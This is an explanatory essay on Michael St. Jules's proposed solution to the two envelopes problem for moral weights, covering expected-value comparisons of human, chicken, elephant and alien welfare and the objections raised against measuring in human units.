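# Michael St. Jules's solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights

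## How the choice of unit reverses comparisons of moral weight

When it is uncertain how much one being matters relative to another, averaging over the possibilities can favour either of them, depending on whose welfare is the unit. This is the two envelopes problem for moral weights. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 February 2024, Michael St. Jules proposed holding the value of human welfare constant when comparing it with the welfare of chickens, insects or artificial systems, and measuring everything else against it. He chose the human unit because human experience is the welfare we know directly.

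A being's moral weight is how much its welfare counts relative to another being's. It is closely related to the being's welfare range, the difference between the best and worst welfare the being can have at a given time. *Welfare Range Estimates*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, illustrates the idea with hens. Suppose a chicken's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, so that if human welfare runs from −50 to 50, chicken welfare runs from −5 to 5. Suppose also that a hen's welfare averages −2.5 in a conventional cage and −1.25 in a cage-free barn. Moving one hen from a cage to a barn gains 1.25 points for each year she lives, which is 2.5% of the 50 points between a human's neutral point and full health. Moving forty hens for a year would therefore be worth about one year of healthy human life.

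Nobody knows that the right figure is a tenth. The usual way to act on an uncertain number is to take its expected value, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. A ticket with an even chance of paying $10 or $20 has an expected value of $15. Using expected values for moral weights causes a problem, because the choice of unit can reverse the comparison.

### The puzzle with money

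Someone puts a sum of money in one envelope and twice that sum in another, shuffles them, and lets you take one. Before opening it, you may swap it for the other. If your envelope contains X, the other contains either 2X or ½X with equal probability, so swapping appears better, with an expected value of ½ × 2X + ½ × ½X = 1.25X. But the same reasoning would then favor swapping back, and nothing in the set-up distinguishes the two envelopes.

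The standard diagnosis is that X, "what I hold", stands for different sums in the two halves of the formula. As Schwitzgebel and Dever point out in *The Two Envelope Paradox*, you would expect to be holding less if you knew yours was the smaller envelope. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, X is $10 when swapping doubles your money and $20 when swapping halves it. You are equally likely to gain or lose $10, so the expected gain is zero.

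They compare the mistake to a choice between two bets on an envelope that holds $1, $2, $10 or $20 with equal probability. The first bet pays double the contents if the envelope holds $1 or $2, and otherwise pays just the contents. The second pays double only if the envelope holds $10 or $20. If X is the amount in the envelope, each bet offers an even chance of X or 2X, so the bets look equally good in units of X. In dollars, the first bet has an expected value of $9 and the second $15.75.

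Schwitzgebel and Dever allow an unknown sum to serve as the unit in an expected-value formula as long as its expected size is the same in every case the formula distinguishes and the payoffs are linear in it. Suppose someone fills your envelope, then tosses a coin, and puts double your sum in the other envelope on heads and half on tails. Your sum, X, has the same expected size whichever way the coin lands, so it is correct to value the other envelope at 1.25X, and you should swap. The arithmetic is the same as in the original puzzle, but the envelopes were filled differently. Much of the dispute over moral weights is about whether human welfare is like an envelope that someone filled before the toss.

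### Two elephants and one human

The moral version grew out of an argument about small brains. Insects might matter as much as humans, and far more would be at stake if they did, so perhaps one should act as though they do. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, credits a writer called DanielLC with noticing in 2009 that the same reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion, since humans might matter vastly more than insects, in which case far more is at stake in helping humans. Carl Shulman made the comparison with the two envelopes problem in 2013.

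In Tomasik's example, two elephants and one human are about to suffer a temporary pain, and you can spare either the human or the two elephants. You give 50% probability to the theory that every individual counts equally and 50% to the theory that individuals count in proportion to their number of neurons. In this example, an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human.

If the value of helping the human is fixed at 1, helping the two elephants is worth 2 on the equal-weight theory and 2 × ¼ = ½ on the neuron-count theory. The average is 1.25, so helping the elephants is better. If the value of helping the two elephants is fixed at 1 instead, helping the human is worth ½ on the equal-weight theory and 2 on the neuron-count theory. The average is again 1.25, so helping the human is better.

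The quarter is a stipulation based on an old estimate of 23 billion neurons for an elephant, against 85 billion for a human. Tomasik says in a footnote that the elephant figure is wrong. A better estimate is 257 billion, with 98% of them in the cerebellum. On the raw count, an elephant would have about three times the moral weight of a human. Both theories would then favour the elephants, and no choice of unit could reverse the comparison, because a reversal requires theories that disagree about which option is better. If cerebellar neurons count for less, however, the elephant's effective count would be much lower.

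### Chickens in human units, humans in chicken units

The two answers differ much more for chickens. Writing in 2018 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy about how to divide money between causes, Holden Karnofsky compared an "animal-inclusive" view, on which a chicken has at least 1% of a human's moral weight, with a "human-centric" view, on which it has effectively none. Someone who gives 50% probability to a weight of 1% and 50% to a weight of zero gets an expected weight of 0.5%. A grant that helps 300,000 chickens then does as much good as one that helps 1,500 humans, and more good than one that helps 1,000 humans. A grant that helps 100,000 chickens does less good than helping 1,000 humans, because it is equivalent to helping 500.

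This is Karnofsky's comparison method A, which uses human-relative units. It holds the value of an improved human life constant and lets the chicken's value vary. Method B instead holds the value of an improved chicken life constant. A human is then worth at most 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view. If the chicken's weight on the human-centric view is exactly zero, that number is infinite, because calculating it means dividing by zero.

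If the zero is replaced with one billionth, method A still gives an expected weight of 0.5%. Under method B, a human is worth either 100 or one billion chickens, with the same equal probabilities. The average is about 500 million. The grant for 300,000 chickens is therefore worth 1,500 humans under method A and less than a thousandth of one human under method B.

Under method A, Karnofsky wrote, a probability of just over 10% on the animal-inclusive view would mean valuing chickens more than 0.1% as much as humans, which would probably direct a great deal of money to animal welfare, given his estimate that corporate campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. Under method B, a probability of just over 10% on the human-centric view has much the same effect as certainty in it. He found method A more intuitive because it implies that on the animal-inclusive view there is "more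 total value at stake in the world as a whole", which seemed right to him. But he admitted he had no clear principle for preferring it.

### Why the two averages disagree

Write C for the value of helping a chicken and H for the value of helping a human. Method A averages the ratio C/H and method B averages H/C. One might expect the two averages to be reciprocals, so that a chicken worth 0.5% of a human goes with a human worth 200 chickens. They are not. If C/H is always positive and has more than one possible value, then

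E[C/H] × E[H/C] > 1,

where E stands for expected value. This is a case of Jensen's inequality: the curve 1/x bends upwards, so the average of the reciprocals is larger than the reciprocal of the average. For the elephants the product is 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. For the chicken that might be worth a billionth of a human it is around 2.5 million.

Each species gets more moral weight when the other species is the unit. Measuring in human units therefore favours chickens, although it may sound like a bias towards humans.

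The inequality does not determine which average to use, and in general neither is correct. *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans 2025) shows that "switch if the average of B/A is above 1" is an invalid rule for choosing between envelopes A and B. The choice should depend on whether E[B] is greater than E[A], with both on the same scale. A decision about chickens and humans similarly needs E[C] and E[H]. Method A gives the right answer if H is constant, because E[C/H] then equals E[C]/E[H], and method B gives the right answer if C is constant. If both vary, the comparison requires the sizes of C and H in each case, which cannot be recovered from the ratios alone.

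In every row below, helping the two elephants is worth twice as much as helping the human under the equal-weight theory and half as much under the neuron-count theory.

| What stays constant | Helping the human (equal weight, neuron count) | Helping two elephants (equal weight, neuron count) | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of helping the human | 1, 1 | 2, ½ | Human 1, elephants 1.25 |
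| Value of helping the elephants | ½, 2 | 1, 1 | Human 1.25, elephants 1 |
| Sum of the two values | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1.5 each |

Someone who knows only the ratios could be in any of these rows.

### Empirical and moral uncertainty

For Tomasik, whether there is a fact about which row is correct depends on what the uncertainty is about. One theory is that elephants count for less because they have fewer neurons. This could mean that animals with fewer neurons feel less intensely. Doubt about that is empirical uncertainty, because it is a claim about the world, even if it is hard to check. The theory could also mean that a feeling matters more if it involves more neural tissue, even if it feels no different. Doubt about that is moral uncertainty, which is about what matters given the facts. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, warns that the two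 are easily confused.

Tomasik thinks the empirical problem can be solved, and he gives an example. Suppose you have a single utility function, which scores how good each outcome is by counting the neurons firing per second in certain pleasure centres of the brain. You can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. Scientists have studied human brains in detail, so you know that the human scores 1. They have studied elephants less, and you think the pair is equally likely to score ½ or 2. Switching from the human to the elephants would lose 0.5 or gain 1, an expected gain of 0.25. Switching from the elephants to the human has an expected loss of 0.25. Creating the elephants is therefore the better choice whichever option you start from.

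The human is a sound unit here because you have measured the human. If scientists had studied elephants first and left the human score in doubt, the same reasoning would make the elephants the sound unit.

Someone who is morally uncertain has more than one utility function to consider. Suppose helping the human is worth 1 under both f₁ and f₂, while helping the two elephants is worth ½ under f₁ and 2 under f₂. With 50% on each function, the averages are 1 for the human and 1.25 for the elephants. But the numbers in a utility function only express how outcomes compare within that function. Multiplying every value in f₁ by 1,000 wouldn't change the choices of anyone who acts on it, but it would change the averages to 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants. Tomasik thinks that no multiplier is the right one, and therefore that the calculation has no right answer.

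The missing piece is an intertheoretic comparison, a claim that some amount of value on one moral theory equals some amount on another. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares it to an exchange rate between currencies and notes that moral theories typically do not come with one. The same problem arises when evaluating a single human life. Tomasik describes a man, Jim, who has a fairly happy life and then some months of terrible cancer. A traditional utilitarian might score the happiness at 10 and the suffering at −1. A utilitarian who gives priority to suffering thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness ten to one, which could be written equally well as 10 and −100 or as 0.1 and −1. If each view gets 50% credence, Jim's life comes out bad overall with the scores 10 and −100, but good overall with 0.1 and −1.

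Tomasik considers stipulating an exchange rate with the "zero-one rule", which sets the worst available outcome at 0 and the best at 1 on every theory. For the elephants, this produces a tie, as in the last row of the table. He does not trust it as a general rule because it would probably favor selfishness for a person unsure whether to care about all animals or only about himself. It is much easier to raise one person's welfare by a given fraction of its range than to do that for every animal on Earth.

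Refusing to compare theories can also lead you to a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory. Suppose you are evenly split between two theories and expect news that will move you ten percentage points towards one of them. You will then choose between an option worth 5 on the theory you favour after the news and 1 on its rival, and an option worth 4 on both. If you act on your favourite theory, you will take the first option whichever way the news goes. Gustafsson shows that, before the news, this plan has an expected value of only 3.4 on *each* theory, compared with 4 for always taking the second option. He finds the same flaw in several other methods that avoid intertheoretic comparisons.

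Tomasik prefers a moral parliament, in which theories bargain or share resources instead of having their values averaged. This might avoid Gustafsson's objection, at least if the theories bargain over whole plans in advance, since both rank the cautious plan higher. If a chicken were equally likely to matter 2/3 or 1/10 as much as a human, Tomasik would imagine a faction within himself for each figure and let the two split his charitable resources between their preferred projects, rather than use the average of 0.38.

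## The argument for measuring welfare against human experience

Until about December 2023, St. Jules was very sceptical of comparing amounts of value across theories, and he had planned to write against doing so for the moral weights of animals. In his February 2024 post, he answers some of the arguments he had intended to make. He credits the post's central idea to Derek Shiller and Adam Shriver, who have both worked on moral weights for Rethink Priorities. They proposed treating the problem as ordinary uncertainty about the world, with our own experience as the starting point.

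The argument has four premises:

1. We value our own experiences directly, and not through a theory of what produces them.
2. Theories of consciousness and welfare try to explain these same experiences, so the value of a human experience can stay constant from one theory to the next.
3. What remains uncertain is how far other beings have something similar, which is an empirical question.
4. We understand the welfare of other species only by comparison with our own.

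St. Jules concludes that an average over theories about other beings should hold the value of human experience constant, as Karnofsky's method A does.

### Knowing how bad pain is

If you believed that the human brain had 100 billion neurons and then learned that it has about 86 billion, you would not decide that your headaches mattered less. Pleasure would not matter less either if it turned out to depend on something other than dopamine or serotonin. St. Jules compares this with the discovery that water is H₂O, which did not change how important water is to human life.

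St. Jules takes another example from Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated for Open Philanthropy which beings matter morally. Muehlhauser imagines spraining his ankle while playing soccer and noticing nothing for five seconds before feeling a rush of pain. He hopes nothing like that pain happens to fish, and he can hope this without knowing what pain consists of. If an injured fish undergoes only what happened in him during the first five seconds, he is not sure he cares.

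The first premise is convincing if you value experience whatever its nature turns out to be, but it fails if you value something because it has a particular nature, and St. Jules allows for such cases. For example, if you think that choices matter because they come from an uncaused will, and you then learn that no such will exists, you lose that reason for valuing them.

The premise also concerns each person's own experience, so St. Jules has to assume that other people's experience is similar. Even your own pain is usually a memory by the time you compare it with a chicken's, and you may remember it as worse or milder than it was. But these are doubts about how bad the pain was, and a better theory of neurons would not make the pain any worse.

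### A common unit for rival theories

The main theories of consciousness have little in common. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts form a unified whole, global workspace theory with the broadcasting of information across the brain, and attention schema theory with the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Proposals for measuring the intensity of welfare differ as much. One counts the relevant neurons, and another counts just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a feeling that a being can detect. Neither proposal includes a way to convert between the two units.

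St. Jules looks for the exchange rate between the theories in the experiences they are meant to explain. These would supply the multiplier that Tomasik could not find for his functions f₁ and f₂, which both give helping the human a value of 1. Suppose that f₁ and f₂ stand for two empirical hypotheses about how much elephants feel. Multiplying f₁ by 1,000 would then mean that human pain is a thousand times worse if the first hypothesis is true. We already know how human pain feels, though, and it feels the same whichever hypothesis is true. On St. Jules's view the multiplier therefore has to be 1, although critics dispute that feeling a pain can settle the question of scale.

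St. Jules explains the idea with an analogy. Suppose you think water is good and more of it is better. You have measured all the liquid water in the world, but you don't know whether ice is also water. If it is, the world contains more water than you had counted, but the liquid water is worth the same as before. A chicken's pain is like the ice. If chickens feel something like human pain, the world contains more suffering than we would otherwise have thought, but human pain is just as bad as before.

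St. Jules also compares the human unit to the gram, which the French first defined as the weight of a cubic centimetre of pure water at the temperature of melting ice. A rougher definition, with impure water and no fixed temperature, would still have been useful, and later definitions could have made the gram more precise while staying close to the original amount. He expects our concept of suffering to develop in the same way.

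Theories can share the common unit only if they value the experiences in the same way. Two accounts of what pleasure is can share it if each is combined with hedonism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. Hedonism and a theory that values satisfying preferences can't share it as easily, because they differ on what is valuable in a human life.

### Is the remaining uncertainty empirical?

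St. Jules argues that if hedonism is true, how bad a person's suffering is for them is plausibly just how bad it seems to them. He says the same of theories that value desires or preferences, each with its own kind of "seeming". Whether a chicken has such seemings, and how strong they are, would then be factual questions, like those about gravity or cancer.

Tomasik rejects this picture of suffering in *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He discusses a review in which Sneddon and colleagues list signs of pain in different groups of animals and conclude that many animals can have pain-like states, though certainty is impossible for any species. Tomasik objects that they treat pain as something separate from these signs, which may or may not accompany them. In his view, "pain experience" is a label for a cluster of responses and internal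 processes, and the listed signs are part of what we mean by it.

*Dissolving confusion about consciousness*, on his Reducing Suffering site, compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious with asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table. You could know everything about the rock and still have to decide whether to call it a table.

Chemists can determine whether ice is water. If chicken suffering is like the ice, the uncertainty is empirical and the second premise supplies the unit. If it is like the rock, someone who knows everything about a chicken's nervous system may still have to decide whether its states count as suffering, and that decision is partly about what to value. Different decisions then amount to different utility functions, again with no exchange rate between them.

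Tomasik doesn't think all the uncertainty is of this kind. He grants that much of what makes suffering important happens deep inside the brain, where it is hard to inspect. Behaviour is then a clue to something we have not yet observed, so it makes sense to be uncertain about it.

Shiller replies to the challenge in a footnote to his October 2024 post, where he attributes it to Tomasik and Carl Shulman. He takes them to mean that "suffering" is a partly evaluative concept and that the physical facts don't determine exactly which states it covers. He finds this more plausible for insects than for chickens. He thinks we can be reasonably confident that insects lack the "robust natural kind" of cognitive state that underlies human consciousness, so it is unclear what else about them we would be trying to discover. He adds that if the facts do leave the matter open, we could express this as indeterminacy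 in an animal's welfare range.

This reply concedes a lot. If the uncertainty about insects is largely moral, the argument for human units is weakest for the animals whose numbers matter most. For chickens, the reply relies on human consciousness being a natural kind, as water is. Tomasik denies this, and the footnote gives no argument for it. A range of possible values also doesn't determine how much weight a donor should put on each end, and averaging the ends brings back the question of whether they share a unit.

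Some evaluative questions would remain even if it were clear that chickens suffer. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* asks whether the duration of an experience should be measured by the clock or by how long it seems to last. Neuroscientists might discover that a minute of pain seems longer to a hen than to a human, but someone would still have to decide whether that makes the hen's minute count for more.

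St. Jules could answer that human pain counts as suffering wherever one draws the line, so it can still serve as the unit. But f₁ and f₂ also agreed about the human. He would also have to claim that human pain matters for the same reason, and to the same degree, on every way of drawing the line. That claim is an intertheoretic comparison, and knowing how pain feels does not establish it. His third premise is most secure for questions such as whether a broken bone sets off the same processing in a hen as in a person.

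### Why not chicken units

The fourth premise explains why humans should not use chickens as the unit instead. St. Jules thinks it makes little sense for us to hold the value of a chicken's suffering constant when we understand it only in relation to ours. (By the same reasoning, intelligent aliens should use their own experience as the unit, which gives rise to an objection from symmetry.)

St. Jules also argues that measuring welfare in chicken units can lead to division by zero. Chickens might not be capable of suffering at all, in which case their moral weight could be exactly zero. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that a chicken matters as much as a human, and think there is a 0.1% chance that it doesn't matter at all. In chicken units, a human is then worth 1 with probability 99.9% and infinity with probability 0.1%, so a human's expected weight is infinite. A pig would also have infinite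 expected weight if there were some chance that pigs matter and chickens don't. St. Jules considers a view with these infinite weights useless for guiding action.

This second argument is weaker than the first. St. Jules concedes in his footnotes that a given kind of human welfare might also turn out not to matter, so using it as the unit would cause the same problem. He also describes a way to avoid dividing by zero: within each moral view, you average a chicken's weight over the empirical possibilities before taking the ratio. The average is positive as long as chickens might matter on that view. The zero is therefore a practical reason to avoid chicken units, and the positive case for human units rests on our direct knowledge of human experience.

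### More than one human unit

The two envelopes problem can arise even within one person, because human welfare includes different things and we can't hold all their values constant if we're uncertain how they compare. Suppose a particular human pain is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as the satisfaction of a particular human preference. By the same arithmetic as for the elephants, the preference is worth 1.25 pains on average if the pain is the unit, but the pain is worth 1.25 preferences on average if the preference is the unit.

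The same can happen between two pains. St. Jules is unsure how bad some of his own pains were relative to others, and he doubts there is a precise fact about it. People may also care about rights, duties and promises, which have no obvious exchange rate with welfare. He sees little reason to choose one of these as the unit for the rest.

St. Jules proposes a separate calculation for each reference point, meaning a particular experience or moral reason that could serve as the unit. Each calculation holds the value of the reference point R constant and gives an expected moral weight for a chicken, E[C_R], and for a human, E[H_R]. If the ratios between some of the reference points are known, one can combine their results by multiplying each E[C_R] by a weight w_R and adding the products, then doing the same for E[H_R]. Otherwise, he would use a method that needs no common unit, such as a moral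 parliament.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hen's expected weight is 0.2 of a human's when welfare is measured by pain and 0.01 when it is measured by preferences. One grant would help 10,000 hens, and another would help 500 humans by a comparable amount. The hens count as much as 2,000 humans under the pain measure, which makes the first grant better, but only as much as 100 under the preference measure, which makes the second better. A moral parliament might divide the money between the two grants.

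This brings St. Jules closer to Tomasik, who gave each possible chicken weight its own faction. St. Jules would average the weights if they reflect uncertainty about what chickens feel and share a reference point, and he would keep separate factions only for separate reference points. A drawback is that there may be no single expected moral weight for a chicken. The results also depend on how finely one divides the reference points, because each new division leaves more for the parliament to settle instead of averaging.

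### A lower bound for chickens

Even without exact weights, St. Jules shows that a fairly modest assumption keeps a chicken's expected weight from being negligible. Let C and H be the moral weights of a chicken and a human, measured against the same reference point. Suppose that neither can be negative and that, for every x > 0,

P(C ≥ x/100) ≥ 0.5 × P(H ≥ x).

In words, whatever level the human's weight might reach, the chicken's weight is at least half as likely to reach a hundredth of that level. It then follows that

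E[C] ≥ 0.005 × E[H].

St. Jules proves this with quantile functions, but there is a shorter proof. The expected value of a quantity that is never negative equals the integral, from zero to infinity, of the probability that it reaches each level:

E[C] = ∫ P(C ≥ y) dy.

Substituting y = x/100 and applying the assumption gives

E[C] = (1/100) ∫ P(C ≥ x/100) dx ≥ (1/100) × 0.5 × ∫ P(H ≥ x) dx = 0.005 × E[H].

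For example, let H be 1 or 10 with equal probability, so E[H] = 5.5. The lowest weights the assumption allows for the chicken are 0 with probability 50%, 0.01 with 25% and 0.1 with 25%. Their expected value is 0.0275, which equals 0.005 × 5.5.

The result matches the 0.5% from Karnofsky's method A but doesn't require H to be constant. It bounds E[C] relative to E[H], the comparison that a decision requires, rather than the average of a ratio. More generally, if the chicken is at least a times as likely to reach b times any given level as the human is to reach that level, its expected weight is at least ab times the human's. Reversing the inequality gives an upper bound.

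The condition must hold at every level, including very high ones. Suppose a human's weight is 1 with probability 99% and one million with probability 1%, while a chicken's never exceeds 1. The human's expected weight is about 10,000, and the chicken's is at most a ten-thousandth of that. Even a small chance that humans matter enormously makes the bound fail, unless chickens also have some chance of mattering on a similar scale.

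St. Jules thinks chickens plausibly meet a condition like this on most major moral theories. For suffering, he considers how a broken bone or a burn would affect each species, and puts the probability that the chicken suffers about as intensely as the human at 5% or more. If that holds for every intensity of human suffering, a is 0.05 and b is about 1, so the chicken's expected weight is at least about 0.05 of the human's. This bound is ten times the one from Karnofsky's figures.

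This estimate can hold up even if suffering might rise steeply with the number of neurons firing. St. Jules also gives some probability to a theory based on the proportion firing, which can be as high in a chicken as in a human. Human experience fits both theories equally well, because the number and proportion rise together in a human brain of fixed size.

The evidence about preferences is less direct. St. Jules cites a 1995 experiment in which Carey and Fry taught pigs to press one lever repeatedly when a drug made them anxious and to alternate between two levers when they weren't. The pigs then applied the distinction to anxiety in general. This suggests that they can classify their own states, which might amount to having a simple concept of something bad. Mason and Lavery (2022) caution that an animal might learn such a response without being aware of the state, much as people can respond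 to images they don't consciously see. St. Jules knows of no such experiment on birds. He also thinks it may be impossible to compare the strength of preferences even between two humans.

Other moral theories give different reasons for concern about chickens. Kant based duties on rationality, but the philosophers Tom Regan and Christine Korsgaard extend ideas of his to other animals. On contractualist theories, we must be able to justify our actions to those they affect. A trustee might speak for the chickens, or their cries and attempts to escape might themselves count as complaints. Farmers may also have special obligations to the animals they bring into existence.

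St. Jules leaves it open whether the bound applies to these last theories. Kant's requirement of rationality may be a moral claim that no discovery about chickens could refute. If Regan and Korsgaard extend Kant's reasons to animals, the human and animal cases share a unit. If they give different reasons for our duties to animals, those reasons might be far weaker than Kant's or not comparable with them. The same problem arises between contractualist theories that protect only rational beings and those that protect others too. C and H may then have no common scale, in which case the inequality can't be stated.

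### Where the method is less convincing

Holding the familiar facts constant might also help to compare philosophical views that differ more widely. St. Jules considers several pairs of such views but doubts that they can be compared this way, because what one view treats as the source of value, the other treats as only a sign or effect of it.

Realists about phenomenal consciousness think that experiences have private, felt qualities. Illusionists think that these qualities don't exist and that introspection misleads us into believing in them. In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, François Kammerer notes that we naturally think some situations are good or bad because of the conscious experiences in them. He has argued that if felt qualities are what makes pain bad, it would be an amazing coincidence for pain to be just as bad without them.

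One could reply that pain is as bad as we thought and we were only mistaken about why. The philosopher Keith Frankish describes a neutral starting point, which is whatever disposes us to judge that our experiences have these special qualities. Realists and illusionists can agree that we have such dispositions. But a realist who values the felt quality itself can imagine a "zombie" with all the same dispositions and no feelings, so for that realist the neutral starting point leaves out what matters. St. Jules still thinks realists and illusionists can each compare theories within their own group, because the members of each group agree on what a theory has to explain.

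Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitude to them, while many antirealists think morality depends on our attitudes. St. Jules would judge torture very negatively on either view, which suggests holding the strength of that judgement constant between them. He also notes that every realist theory has a subjectivist counterpart that recognises the same moral facts but takes them to depend on someone's attitudes. But a realist would treat the judgement only as evidence about torture and accept that it could be wrong, whereas a subjectivist would say the judgement is what makes torture wrong.

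The last pair concerns people who do not yet exist. Total utilitarianism counts the welfare of any additional person as a gain. Person-affecting views count only what is better or worse for particular people, and on many of them there is no reason to create a happy person. The philosopher Stefan Riedener argued in 2019 that we should not assume, without an explanation, that we have badly misjudged our everyday reasons. He therefore gives our reasons to benefit existing people the same strength on both views. Total utilitarianism then includes every reason found in the person-affecting view and adds others, so it tends to prevail when we are uncertain between the two. Riedener is more cautious if the person-affecting view is Kantian, since we might then have misjudged many reasons besides those to benefit people.

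St. Jules doubts that the reasons are the same even in the simpler case. Someone with a person-affecting view may care that things go well from the point of view of whoever is affected, rather than valuing welfare as such. A merely possible person has no point of view. Someone with this view and a total utilitarian may agree that a headache is bad but disagree about why, in which case the headache does not give them a common unit.

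## Objections from symmetry, prior beliefs and scale

Even if two theories of chicken pain share a reference point, averaging over them in human units may still be a mistake. Readers raised several objections of this kind in the comments on St. Jules's post and on Shiller's October 2024 post defending Rethink Priorities' estimates. In most of these objections, readers asked why we should hold our own experience constant when another being could do the same with its own.

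### Aliens who use their own unit

St. Jules raises the first objection himself. Suppose intelligent aliens undergo "a-suffering", which resembles human suffering but may lack some of its functions or have extra ones. Even if humans and aliens were equally impartial and agreed on the probability of every possible ratio between the two kinds of suffering, each group would prioritize the other when using units based on its own suffering.

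A commenter called titotal, writing under Shiller's post, turned this into a rescue case. You and a friend are on a spaceship when you meet two aliens from a civilisation about as advanced as ours. An accident sends your friend and one of the aliens drifting off in different directions. You and the other alien can save only one of them, and your friend is slightly closer. To keep things simple, titotal stipulates that moral worth is proportional to the number of neurons. You call the human number N, and you think the alien has a 25% chance of having N/10 neurons, a 50% chance of having N and a 25% chance of having 10N. The expected number is

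0.25 × N/10 + 0.5 × N + 0.25 × 10N = 3.025N,

so you decide to save the alien. Your alien counterpart makes the same calculation about humans, values your friend at 3.025 aliens, and wants to save your friend. titotal thinks both of you are clearly wrong. The situation is symmetrical, so you should value the two equally and save whoever is closer.

Shiller replies that the two rescuers have different evidence, because each knows only what its own experience is like. St. Jules adds that they may value different things. He compares them to a utilitarian who cares about pleasure and one who cares about preferences. These two can disagree about whom to help without either making a mistake in reasoning.

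These replies have some force for a-suffering, but they don't fit the rescue case well, because both rescuers value neurons and you can't count your neurons by introspection. To remove any other clues, titotal also stipulates that the aliens wear spacesuits you can't see into, and that neither spaceflight nor skill at moral reasoning depends much on neuron count.

Shiller has a better reply. He starts with a bet that costs $1 and has a 25% chance of paying $0.10, a 50% chance of paying $1 and a 25% chance of paying $10. The expected payout is $3.025, so the bet is worth taking. He then makes the payout depend on how many neurons aliens have relative to humans, with the same probabilities. Next he raises the stakes to sums comparable to the value of a life, and finally he replaces the money with human and alien lives. Anyone who takes the first bet but values the lives equally has to explain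 what changed between the two cases.

One answer is that the value of a human life, unlike that of a dollar, may depend on how the neuron counts turn out. If you start with no reason to expect either species to have more neurons, finding that aliens have ten times as many is partly evidence that humans have unusually few. On titotal's stipulation, human lives would then be worth less than you had supposed. The bet therefore supports Shiller only if you know N and, given its size, still think 10N is as likely as N/10.

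St. Jules also points out that chickens, unlike the aliens, have no opposing view about how to weigh the two species. titotal answers that this is only because chickens can't follow the argument, and that the method is supposed to weigh beings by what they feel, not their intelligence. If the method fails for aliens, it probably fails for chickens too.

### Paying to switch

Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on St. Jules's post, argued that the disagreement leads to worse outcomes. In his thought experiment, you reason about what is best before you know whether you are a human or an alien. You then find out, remember your experiences, and predictably give up some value to benefit the other species. If humans and aliens are equally likely to be in this position, the world would be better off if nobody did this.

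Cotton-Barratt gives a second example without aliens. Two people agree that bednets are equally likely to be twice as good as deworming or half as good. One studies bednets and learns how much good they do. Taking that amount as fixed, she calculates that the expected value of deworming is 1.25 times as high. The other studies deworming and, by the same reasoning, comes to prefer bednets. Each is 10% more effective in the field they have studied, but this is less than the 25% advantage they see in the other field, so both switch and waste their expertise. They would have done better to agree in advance to stay in the fields they studied. Cotton-Barratt adds that even one person, about to toss a coin to decide which field to study, would want to commit to staying in it.

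Lukas Finnveden offers a simpler version in a comment on Shiller's post. Someone has lost all her memories and no longer knows what pain or pleasure is like. She thinks an alien might be twice as valuable as a human, equally valuable or half as valuable, and has no preference about which to help, so she accepts a penny to help humans instead of aliens. Then she has some experiences, uses them as her unit of value, and decides that aliens matter more in expectation. She pays two pennies to switch back, for a net loss of one penny that she would have incurred whatever her experiences had been like.

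St. Jules sees three ways to respond to Cotton-Barratt:

- Accept the cost, and let humans and aliens reduce it by making a deal.
- Keep giving weight to both points of view after learning which species you belong to, and decide between them with something like a moral parliament.
- Choose a common scale and a prior, meaning a set of probabilities held before the evidence comes in, even though the choice would be very arbitrary.

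St. Jules finds the first two defensible and thinks the first requires accepting little. The two charity workers have learned different things, and they can trade. But trading requires them to communicate, and Cotton-Barratt had asked what they should do if they will later be out of contact. For the person with the coin, St. Jules is reluctant to recommend a commitment that she will regret whichever way the coin lands. He concedes that she knows she could have gathered evidence that would have made her stay, and that she shouldn't ignore this. This concession is substantial, since humans are in the same position with regard to aliens and know that if we had their experiences, we would favour humans.

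The second option is a form of epistemic modesty that gives weight to other beings' views about what matters. It would bring humans and aliens closer to agreement, but it is hard to apply to chickens. As far as anyone knows, chickens have no impartial view about human welfare, and many of them fear us. Deferring to them would not produce anything like Karnofsky's method B, on which humans matter astronomically more than chickens. One could instead imagine an impartial being with a chicken's capacity for suffering and ask what it would think, but St. Jules calls this speculative and weird.

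St. Jules replies that nobody is ever in the position of the amnesiac in Finnveden's objection, because we all have experiences before we have theories about them. He adds that if the amnesiac knows she is human, she can predict that she will come to favour aliens, so she can favour them from the start.

St. Jules also considers someone who remembers stubbing a toe but doesn't know whether she is a human or an alien. She can assign that toe stub a value of 1 either way. If she would value the other species' toe stubs at 1.25 on average whichever species she belongs to, and the odds of being human are even, then each species' toe stubs are worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.25 = 1.125 to her. The comparison no longer depends on which species' toe stub is the unit. Once she learns her species, she will prefer to help the other one, but she loses nothing by her own measure, since helping the other species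 was always worth 1.25 of her own toe stubs. The loss appears only when someone puts human and alien toe stubs on a single scale, as Cotton-Barratt does. St. Jules admits that this approach is less useful for chickens, because it is hard for someone to be unsure whether she is a chicken, and the reference experience has to be one that every being in the comparison could have had.

### Priors about how much experience matters

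In the money puzzle, someone who opens an envelope and finds $100 should usually stop thinking that the other is equally likely to hold $50 or $200, because the odds depend on what sums she expected to find. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating aliens and chickens the same way, by comparing how much experience we should have expected to have with how much we actually have.

Shiller uses this idea to answer Finnveden. To learn from experience how good human life is, the amnesiac needs a prior over the possible values of human experience and of alien experience. She is guaranteed to lose money only if, whatever she discovers, alien experience remains equally likely to be worth twice or half as much as human experience. Ordinary priors don't allow this. If each species' experience is worth either N/2 or N, and one is worth twice the other, then once she discovers that human experience is worth N,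 she knows that alien experience is worth N/2.

Suppose the values of human and alien experience are equally likely to be (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 4) or (4, 2). This prior is symmetric between the two species. The amnesiac starts out helping humans and may switch to aliens after she learns the human value.

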